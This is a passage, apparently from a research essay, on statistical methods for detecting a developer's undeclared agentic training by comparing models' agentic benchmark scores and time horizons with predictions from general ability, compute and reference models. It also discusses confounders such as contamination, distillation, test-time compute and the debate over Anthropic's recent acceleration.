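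One of their results matters a good deal for a tool-only rule. RL on mathematics alone raised the Qwen model's first-try success rate on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8% to 9.9%. The developer in the running example could get a similar improvement from the RL it declared. A better score on planning problems is therefore weak evidence of hidden agentic training, unless reference models with the same kind of mathematics RL failed to improve on them. The reference models would also need to start from a similar base model, because the same RL lowered Gemma's first-try success rate on BoxNet.

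The size of a gain also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised the share of problems a model solved on its first try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, however, the share the Qwen model solved at least once in 1,024 tries also rose, from 34% to 51%. An outsider has to score the reference models and the suspect model with the same number of attempts, or the difference in scoring could by itself create a residual.

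Larger base models tend to gain more from the same RL. Khatri and colleagues found that their larger mixture-of-experts model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Gains measured on small open models may therefore underestimate the gains of larger ones, which would make honest developers of large models look suspicious.

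The most direct solution is to repeat the declared post-training on a similar open model. Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. For a model with 14 billion parameters, generating and learning from that many tokens takes at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the running example's declared compute. That is little enough for a regulator to repeat the training on two or three base models, and the differences between their gains would show how much error to allow. If the gains on a planning test were +6, +1 and −3 points, for example, a gain 5 points above their average would be very weak evidence of a gain beyond what the declared training explains.

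## Measuring excess long-horizon and tool-use skill

Better pretraining tends to raise most of a model's scores together, while agentic training mostly helps on long tasks with tools. An outsider can therefore predict a model's agentic score from its scores on other tests and measure the gap between the actual and predicted scores. This method doesn't use declared compute, so errors in the compute figure and the scaling law can't distort the result, but it also can't show whether the developer declared its compute honestly.

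### Predicting one score from the others

The simplest version fits a straight line to a set of reference models:

A = a + bG + e

A is a model's score on long tasks with tools. G is its average score on tests that involve neither, such as science questions and short programming problems. The last term, e, is the part of A that the line does not predict. Ideally, the reference models come from developers that did no agentic training, so that the line shows how much agentic skill comes with general ability alone.

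Suppose the outsider has six such models (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Reference model | G | A | A predicted by the line | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 50 | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| 3 | 60 | 17 | 20 | −3 |
| 4 | 60 | 23 | 20 | +3 |
| 5 | 70 | 21 | 25 | −4 |
| 6 | 80 | 32 | 30 | +2 |

The least-squares line is A = −10 + 0.5G, and the models typically fall about 3.8 points from it.

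Suppose two developers release models X and Y with identical declared training. A forecast from compute gives both models a G of 60 and an agentic score of 20. Both score 33 on the agentic test, so by that forecast they look equally suspicious. But X has a G of 80, and Y has a G of 62. From these values, the line predicts agentic scores of 30 for X and 21 for Y, leaving excesses of 3 and 12 points. The standard errors of prediction are 4.8 and 4.1 points, so r is 0.6 for X and 2.9 for Y. X is a better model than its declaration suggests, but its agentic score is ordinary for a model that good. Y's G is close to the forecast, but its agentic score is unusually high.

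With only six reference models, the outsider has a rough estimate of the spread around the line, which weakens the evidence against Y. Allowing for that uncertainty, about 2 in 100 honest models would show an excess this large, compared with about 2 in 1,000 if the outsider knew the spread exactly.

The choice of tests for G can also bias the prediction. The developer in the running example used RL on mathematics, so its model should be better at mathematics than other models of similar general ability. If mathematics counts heavily in G, the line will probably predict too high an agentic score and hide part of any excess. The outsider could use reference models with similar mathematics RL, or treat mathematics as a separate predictor, though a separate predictor requires more reference models.

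No benchmark predicts another very closely. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. At a correlation of 0.68, the typical prediction error is about 73% as large as the original spread of scores. These correlations are probably higher than they would be among models of similar strength, because some of the benchmarks cover several years of releases, and models released years apart differ on almost any task.

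An index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), works better than a single test. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, though Epoch AI notes that high values are expected because the index includes each of these benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes a curve of each benchmark's expected score at every ECI value, which outsiders can use as a prediction. But the ECI includes agentic benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, so agentic training raises the prediction along with the score. A fair test would recalculate the index without the agentic benchmarks.

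### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) generalized this regression in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. To these scores they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

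One component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a component for reasoning and another for programming brought the total to about 97%. Ruan and colleagues then linked these components to compute and to harder tasks. Written for scores instead of error rates, their law is:

S = ν + θ log C

log(A / (1 − A)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

C is training compute, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components. The constants α and β are the same for every model family, but ν and θ differ because some recipes turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The left-hand side of the equation for A is the log-odds of success, so the law can't predict a score below 0% or above 100%.

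A developer with unusually good data would have a higher ν or θ, and its agentic scores would rise by the amount the equation for A predicts. Agentic training that did little for general ability would instead raise a model's agentic score above that prediction.

Within each family, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues tested the link with agentic skill on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They report that their law, using only models below the level of GPT-3.5, precisely predicted GPT-4's performance. Programming ability mattered most, so an outsider should include programming tests in G. Otherwise, a tool-only developer that trained on a lot of code could appear to have broken the rule.

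This is good evidence that agentic skill used to be predictable from general ability. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, before agentic RL was common among leading developers. The study didn't test whether a model with undeclared agentic training would stand out.

### Separating agentic skill from general ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same kind of analysis to newer models and more benchmarks. A general component accounted for about half of the variance. The next largest component contrasted agentic tasks with vision and mathematics:

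| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

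The component is called "Claudiness" because its five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But the component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing benchmark scores with estimates based on similar models.

The component would also make a poor detector. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest scores on it, although *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives the model a METR time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, longer than the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes. GPT-5 was also strong in mathematics, which lowers a model's score on the component. Predicting the agentic score from the other scores at least avoids treating weak mathematics as a sign of agentic skill.

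A newer comparison suggests how much honest developers' models differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI and 164 on a version limited to software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and 167. Relative to their general scores, Fable is 5 points better at software than Astra, and both companies openly sell coding agents. A gap of this size between two models can't be evidence of hidden training.

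An outsider could also compare a model's agentic score with its score on tasks that recent RL has helped less. One candidate is WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. A single straight line best fitted progress on an index Epoch AI built from WeirdML results. But on three other measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

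Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. If so, a model with a long time horizon but an ordinary WeirdML score would be more suspicious than one that did well on both. But the evidence is weak. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The contrast also doesn't isolate agentic training, since the mathematics index accelerated too.

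### Forecasts of agent performance and their outcome

Pimpale and colleagues tested how well various measures predict benchmark scores by fitting curves to the older of 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and predicting the scores of the newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they used the main component of a model's other benchmark scores, 8.0 with Elo ratings (which come from users choosing the better of two models' answers), 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date. Predictions from a model's other scores therefore had about a third less error than predictions from its compute, even without the false compute figures that a dishonest developer might declare.

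They also tested the six complete forecasting methods on frontier models, meaning those that had the best score so far for their date or compute. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

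None of the six benchmarks in this test was agentic, and there were few frontier models, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast agentic scores by predicting Elo rating from release date, then score from Elo rating. They used release date instead of compute because developers no longer published compute figures for most leading models. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified for models in a simple agent program and 87% for the best public set-ups. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66% respectively.

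The 87% forecast was somewhat too high. The best SWE-bench score was 75% around August 2025, according to a comment in tdo's thread, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The forecast missed by about 6 points, which is within the method's typical error.

The forecast for simple agent programs was much too low. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of the problems using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model little more than a command line. That score was 20 points above the forecast, about twice the method's typical error. The comparison is inexact, partly because Pimpale and colleagues' own program stopped after 50 messages.

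Agentic training is a plausible reason, because a model that has practised long tasks needs less help from the program around it. But reasoning models also became common in 2025, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that compute for longer before answering. An investigator who had trusted the forecasts would have flagged several leading developers at once without knowing whether agentic training or reasoning was responsible.

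The agent program alone can also create a large gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' program, while the best public set-up listed for the same model reached 62.2%. That 29-point difference is larger than any gain from the published agentic training recipes. The outsider therefore has to run the reference models and the suspect model in the same program, with the same limits on messages and tokens.

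### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons cover a much wider range of ability than a single benchmark like SWE-bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for measuring them, which starts by estimating how long a human expert takes on each task.

The main version has 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

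METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56 and an α of about 4.0. On the same curve, GPT-5 would solve a little over a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

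METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. A forecast of agentic skill therefore needs recent reference models. Even at the seven-month pace, an outsider using reference models from a year earlier would predict a horizon about 1.7 doublings too short.

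### How uncertain a horizon is

A horizon estimate becomes much less precise when a model solves most of the available tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that more of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses.

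The usual intervals also leave out errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates how much these matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Including random uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| A systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

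A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. For comparison, RL in one of the published recipes raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from about 23% to 42%. If agentic training improved success on METR's tasks by the same amount, and the curve were as steep as GPT-5's, the model's horizon would grow by about 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three. A systematic error in human times could therefore be nearly as large as the effect an investigator is looking for.

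Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also affect the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and found a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t with a curve whose slope could vary, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the curve was nearly flat, so longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

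For weaker models, a large excess in horizon may reflect only a small difference in ability. For example, if a tool-only developer's declared training predicts a horizon of 5 minutes and its model reaches 20, the excess is two doublings, but the difference in ability may be small. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that researchers could plot α, the model's estimated ability, instead of its horizon. An outsider could calculate the excess in α as well.

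They also found that running a model on the same task many times adds less information than one might expect. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either always succeeded or always failed, whereas the expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent. An outsider with a limited budget would therefore learn more by adding tasks than by repeating them.

### Errors that cancel

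Many errors in the human times cancel when the outsider uses the same tasks for the prediction and the test. Suppose the prediction from reference models is a 30-minute horizon and the suspect model reaches 4 hours, an excess of three doublings. If all the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the correct horizons are 13 and 104 minutes, and the excess is still three doublings. If the prediction came from another set of tasks with accurate human times, the correct excess would be only 1.8 doublings (from 30 to 104 minutes).

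The error doesn't fully cancel if it depends on task length. Human times for long tasks are more often guesses, and these guesses affect a suspect model with a 4-hour horizon more than reference models with 30-minute horizons. The outsider can avoid this by ignoring human times and comparing how often the models succeed on each task.

Testing the models on the same tasks also removes some of the luck in METR's choice of tasks, since an unusually easy task helps all the models. It doesn't remove chance variation between runs, any difference in how well the agent program suits each model, or any advantage a model gets from having seen the tasks during training.

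Predicting performance on one kind of task and testing on another can introduce a far larger error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, both more than five doublings. Real work is messier than a benchmark with automatic scoring. An outsider who predicted performance on METR's tasks and then tested a model on real office work could miss even a large amount of hidden agentic training.

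### Whether a clean baseline still exists

The comparison needs reference models without agentic training, and few leading models in late 2026 qualify. One might also object that a sufficiently capable model will be a good agent even without agentic training.

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities that bear on this objection. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so anything that improves a model at one task improves it at the rest. Agentic training would then also raise the scores in G, leaving little excess to detect. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and a model trained only as a tool would lag behind on agentic tasks.

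The success of the GPT-4 prediction favours the deep view, at least for models of that period. Most later evidence favours the contingent view. Published agentic recipes nearly doubled some models' software scores without any new pretraining, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved far more on SWE-bench than on Anthropic's general index. Epoch AI considers Claudiness only weak evidence and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks. The high correlations between benchmarks are consistent with both views, because they would also appear if every large developer trained its models for everything at once. A tool-only developer wouldn't train that way, so correlations among its competitors' models are a poor guide to its own.

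General ability probably brings some agentic skill, which the regression already allows for through b. The lack of clean reference models is a harder problem. If all the references had agentic training, a model secretly given the same training would have an r near zero, and a model from an honest tool-only developer would fall below the line.

One way around this is to fit one line to models without agentic training and another to models with it. In the invented example, suppose the agentic line predicts 40 for model Y. Y's score of 33 is 12 points above the non-agentic line and 7 below the agentic one. If both predictions have a standard error of about 4 points, Y fits neither line well, but it is closer to the agentic one. A tool-only model with an accurate training declaration should usually fall near the non-agentic line.

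Suitable models for the non-agentic line are still hard to find. Models from 2023 have little enough agentic training but are too weak, so the line would have to extend far beyond their skill level. Newer open models often have some agentic training. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the starting point for two of the published recipes, describes an RL stage in which the model used tools over several turns. Even a base model may have seen records of agents at work in its pretraining text, and outsiders rarely know what that text contained.

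For a model like the one in the running example, the open base models on which a regulator repeated the declared post-training could also serve as references here. They would not be perfectly clean, but an honest developer's model would probably also have any agentic skill they picked up from ordinary web text. This approach doesn't work for the strongest commercial models, because no open base model matches them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models that top the ECI fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. That suggests general scores don't guarantee agentic skill at the top of the range either, but it doesn't show how well those models would have done without agentic training.

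## Other causes of an unexplained gain

A model can beat its forecast on long tasks that involve tools even if its developer did no agentic training. The test questions may have leaked, the model may have learned from a stronger one, or the testers may have given it more computing time than the reference models had. These causes tend to produce different patterns in the scores, and an investigator can test for most of them.

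### Leaked test questions

Contamination usually starts when someone posts a test's questions or answers online and a developer's web crawler collects them. The model can then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. If a share f of the questions leaked, and the model solves a fraction m of those and p of the rest, contamination adds f × (m − p) to its score.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* looks at an earlier version of METR's task set, in which 97 of the 170 tasks came from a collection called HCAST. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those are among the 97. If 34% of a test leaked, and a model solves 90% of the leaked tasks and 30% of the others, contamination adds about 20 points to its score. Agentic RL added as much to Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified. The leak in this example is close to a worst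 case, because a single solution among trillions of training tokens may leave little trace in the model.

An outsider can score the leaked and unleaked tasks separately. Agentic training should raise the score on both groups. Tasks with public solutions may be easier, so the outsider should check whether the gap between the two groups is wider for the suspect model than for the reference models.

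New questions make a cleaner test, and the AIME mathematics competition has them every year. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 exam. But a year's AIME has only 30 questions. For a model that solves half of them, a single run has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so modest inflation of any one model's score would be hard to detect.

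New long tasks take far more work to make. With METR's usual four engineers per task, fifty new eight-hour tasks could take 1,600 hours of skilled work. It takes less work to change the numbers, the file names and the location of the bug in existing tasks, so that a memorised solution no longer works. The outsider should run the reference models on the changed tasks too, in case the changes made them harder.

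Contamination can also hide an excess. If the leaked questions come from the general tests that make up G, the predicted agentic score will be too high and the gap will look smaller than it is.

### Practice on the test's kind of task

A developer can raise a score without any leak by training on tasks that resemble the test, which teaches the model what the questions look like and what form the answers should take. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, compared older and newer models on MMLU and GSM8K and found that the newer models scored higher at the same pretraining compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific examples and retested them. Nearly all of the newer models' advantage disappeared, so much of the apparent progress at fixed compute had come from training on similar tasks, which the older models lacked.

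Long-task tests may be easy to practise for because they contain so few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. It suggests that a developer could get ahead by fine-tuning on prompts about two common topics in the test, cybersecurity and training machine-learning models. Solving 9 of the 14 tasks instead of 7 raises the success rate from 50% to 64%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would roughly double the time horizon, though the effect would be smaller in practice because METR fits the curve to all the tasks.

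An outsider who can fine-tune the suspect model could give all the models the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. In an invented example, the suspect model scores 40% on an agentic test and the reference models average 21%. After they all train on the same few hundred successful attempts, the suspect model scores 42% and the reference models average 38%, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 4. Most of the original gap probably came from familiarity with the tools and the command format.

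That result wouldn't clear the developer, because part of the gain from published agentic recipes comes from teaching format, and a model with undeclared agentic training could show the same pattern. Practice on multi-step tasks with tools is also agentic training by definition, whatever its purpose. Equal practice is more useful for the short tests in G, where a tool-only developer may practise without limit.

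### Skill inherited from other models

In distillation, the student model inherits ability from its teacher, but its compute figure can leave out the teacher's training.

Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, shows how large the effect can be. It has 14 billion parameters, like the model in the running example, and Microsoft trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, a large share of them written by other models. The 6ND formula gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 7 × 10²³ FLOP or so used for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Epoch AI gives phi-4 an ECI score of 131.0 and Llama 3.1 8B a score of 115.4, so an outsider who had predicted phi-4's score from Llama 3.1 8B's would have found an excess of almost 16 points. Phi-4 also matched Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 129.0 with about 45 times as much compute. Careful data selection probably explains some of the excess, and phi-4 is five months newer than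 the Llama models.

Distilled models tend to be strong in the subjects that the teacher's answers covered. If the teacher wrote only mathematics solutions, the student should improve mainly at mathematics, and a large excess on long tasks would need another explanation. A regulator could check this by fine-tuning an open base model on the same solutions and measuring the change in its agentic score. If the suspect model scores higher on agentic tasks than every model it could have learned from, distillation is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

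A model can also gain agentic skill from records of agents at work. Pan and colleagues nearly tripled a model's SWE-bench score by post-training it on a few hundred such records, which a tool-only rule would forbid. But users and researchers also post these records online, and a developer may collect them with the rest of its web text. They would probably have a much weaker effect when diluted in trillions of tokens of pretraining data, though there seems to be no good estimate of the effect's size.

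Accidental exposure should affect every developer that crawled the web in the same months, so reference models with equally recent data are a fair control. A regulator with access to the pretraining data could also search it for commands followed by a computer's output. A developer that deliberately added millions of these records could give its model agentic skill without any agentic post-training. Anyone writing a tool-only rule would have to decide whether to allow this.

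### Better data and architecture

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the training data differed and they couldn't compare them by loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model design was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

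If data improves at a steady pace, a developer whose data is two years ahead of its competitors' would get the benefit of about 2.3 times its actual compute. That raises a score of 69% to 73% under the direct law from the section on benchmark scores, with the same invented constants. This advantage is only slightly larger than the error in a well-documented compute figure. But the estimate comes from models with a hundred-thousandth of the running example's compute, so the benefit of better data may be different at full scale.

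Specialised data can have a far larger effect on a narrow set of tasks. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which such data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A tool-only developer with an exceptional collection of code might therefore have a model that does unusually well on software tasks. The model should also do well on short programming problems, so an outsider who includes those problems in G will predict a higher agentic score for it.

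If a developer attributes an excess to its data, a regulator can ask for a sample. The regulator could then train one small model on the sample and another on a public collection, and compare their scores. A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven hours on one H100. An improvement in architecture is harder to check without the developer's code, but competitors often find similar improvements within about a year. Zhang and colleagues note that if a new class of recipe appeared, too many newer models would exceed the old capability boundary. If only one developer's models exceed it, the cause can't be a recipe that the whole field has adopted.

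### Software and running budget

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. Goemans and colleagues give two examples of gains from using more compute during the test. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers used a method that repeatedly combines many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Gemini 3 is the better model overall (DeepSeek-V3.2 is 6.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI).

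OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which spend more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI has scored five of them alongside the standard versions:

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

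Each difference is within the uncertainty of the scores, but the Pro version scores higher in all five comparisons, and the gap seems to be growing. Three points is about what the best reasoning models gain in two and a half months. Software can make a much larger difference on a single benchmark. On one, two agent programs running Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29 points apart.

Extra computing at run time is the easiest cause to test for. The outsider runs every model in the same program at several token budgets and plots the scores. If the excess disappears at equal budgets, the extra computing explains it. If the suspect model pulls further ahead as the budget grows, it is making better use of its tokens than the reference models.

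### How well models use extra tokens

METR researchers hypothesize that this last kind of difference explains a puzzle about OpenAI's models. The company's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed pace at that time. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested in a note of 5 December 2026 that models differ in how effectively they turn extra output tokens into better answers. Getting better at this can raise a model's benchmark scores while barely changing its loss, and both indices let models use tokens flexibly. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of tokens and its recent progress mostly from lower loss, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

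The hypothesis fits the years before 2026 well, when o1, with its long chains of thought, far outscored GPT-4o at the same loss.

The months since February are harder to explain. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by 8.8 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured should have added about 21 points between GPT-5.3 Codex in February and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Epoch AI's scores for the two models differ by only 4.8 points. Slower progress in token use could not explain the shortfall, because the lower loss alone should have added the 21 points. Either OpenAI's models became worse at using tokens, which seems unlikely, or a given fall in loss now adds much less to the index. The rate comes from only two models, so it may have been too high from the start. The models' loss may also have fallen faster on OpenAI's own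 code than on other text.

If the hypothesis is right, a tool-only developer's permitted training can teach this skill. RL on mathematics rewards a model for reasoning coherently at length, which should also help on long tasks with tools. Unless the reference models had similar mathematics RL, an honest developer's model could show an unexplained gain that grows with the token budget, just as a secretly trained agent's might.

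### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

Researchers can agree that a developer's models have improved faster than expected and still disagree about why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined such a case with unusual access to the company's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

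nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale reasoning RL simply reached Anthropic a year late, argues from the size of the change. If AI-assisted research had doubled the pace of a field that RL had already sped up, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Epoch AI's public scores roughly fit this account:

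| Company | First period | ECI points a year | Second period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 |

OpenAI's standard models show no second acceleration in these figures. The rates are rough, because a three-point error in one score would change Anthropic's second rate by more than four points a year. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before its rate changed. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic waited until late 2025 to use reasoning RL on a large scale.

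Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double a company's overall progress. Part of that progress comes from growing training compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

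Direct measurements of researchers' speed are much lower, though none measures quite the same thing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This understates the total benefit of AI because both groups had an AI assistant. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the quality of the code hasn't changed, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' effective output, though other METR staff disagree.

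OpenAI's experience may count against AI-assisted research as the main cause. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents much more than before, and that each contributor now changes about eight times as many lines of code. Yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If AI assistance doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar effect, since its models are not far behind. A shortage of computing power for experiments could explain why their number has levelled off, but it would also limit how much the extra code speeds up research.

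Part of the acceleration may also be a one-off jump from training a larger model. Mowshowitz concedes that the public scores alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. In the public scores, Anthropic's rate for the second period falls from 22.4 points a year to 18.0 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, one of the company's largest models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the possibility of an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute, and doubts that AI had made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

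RL doesn't affect pretraining loss, so the losses Kaplan published help somewhat in choosing between these accounts. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.025 a year, only slightly faster than its long-run average of 0.020. The first months of the acceleration are therefore compatible with late RL. Since April the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year, which RL can't explain but AI-assisted research or larger training runs could. Cotra describes METR's view similarly, as a mix of causes at first with AI assistance mattering more later. Anthropic has published no losses for models released between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. They would show whether pretraining had already sped up in late 2025, when the scores did.

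## How wide the total error is and what gap counts as evidence

An outsider who has tested for leaked questions, distillation and extra running time may still have a gap to explain. Whether 10 or 20 points is a lot depends on s, the typical error of the whole prediction, which combines the errors of the separate steps:

s² = (slope × error in log compute)² + recipe error² + elicitation error² + test noise²

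Each term is a standard error, here in ECI points. The slope is the number of points a model gains for each tenfold increase in compute, and the error in log compute is in powers of ten. The errors are squared before they are added, so the largest one mostly determines the total. For example, errors of 6 and 2 points combine to only 6.3 points.

### An error budget for the running example

Meta's Llama models give a rough idea of the slope. Within each generation, Meta trained every size on about the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters. These are Epoch AI's scores:

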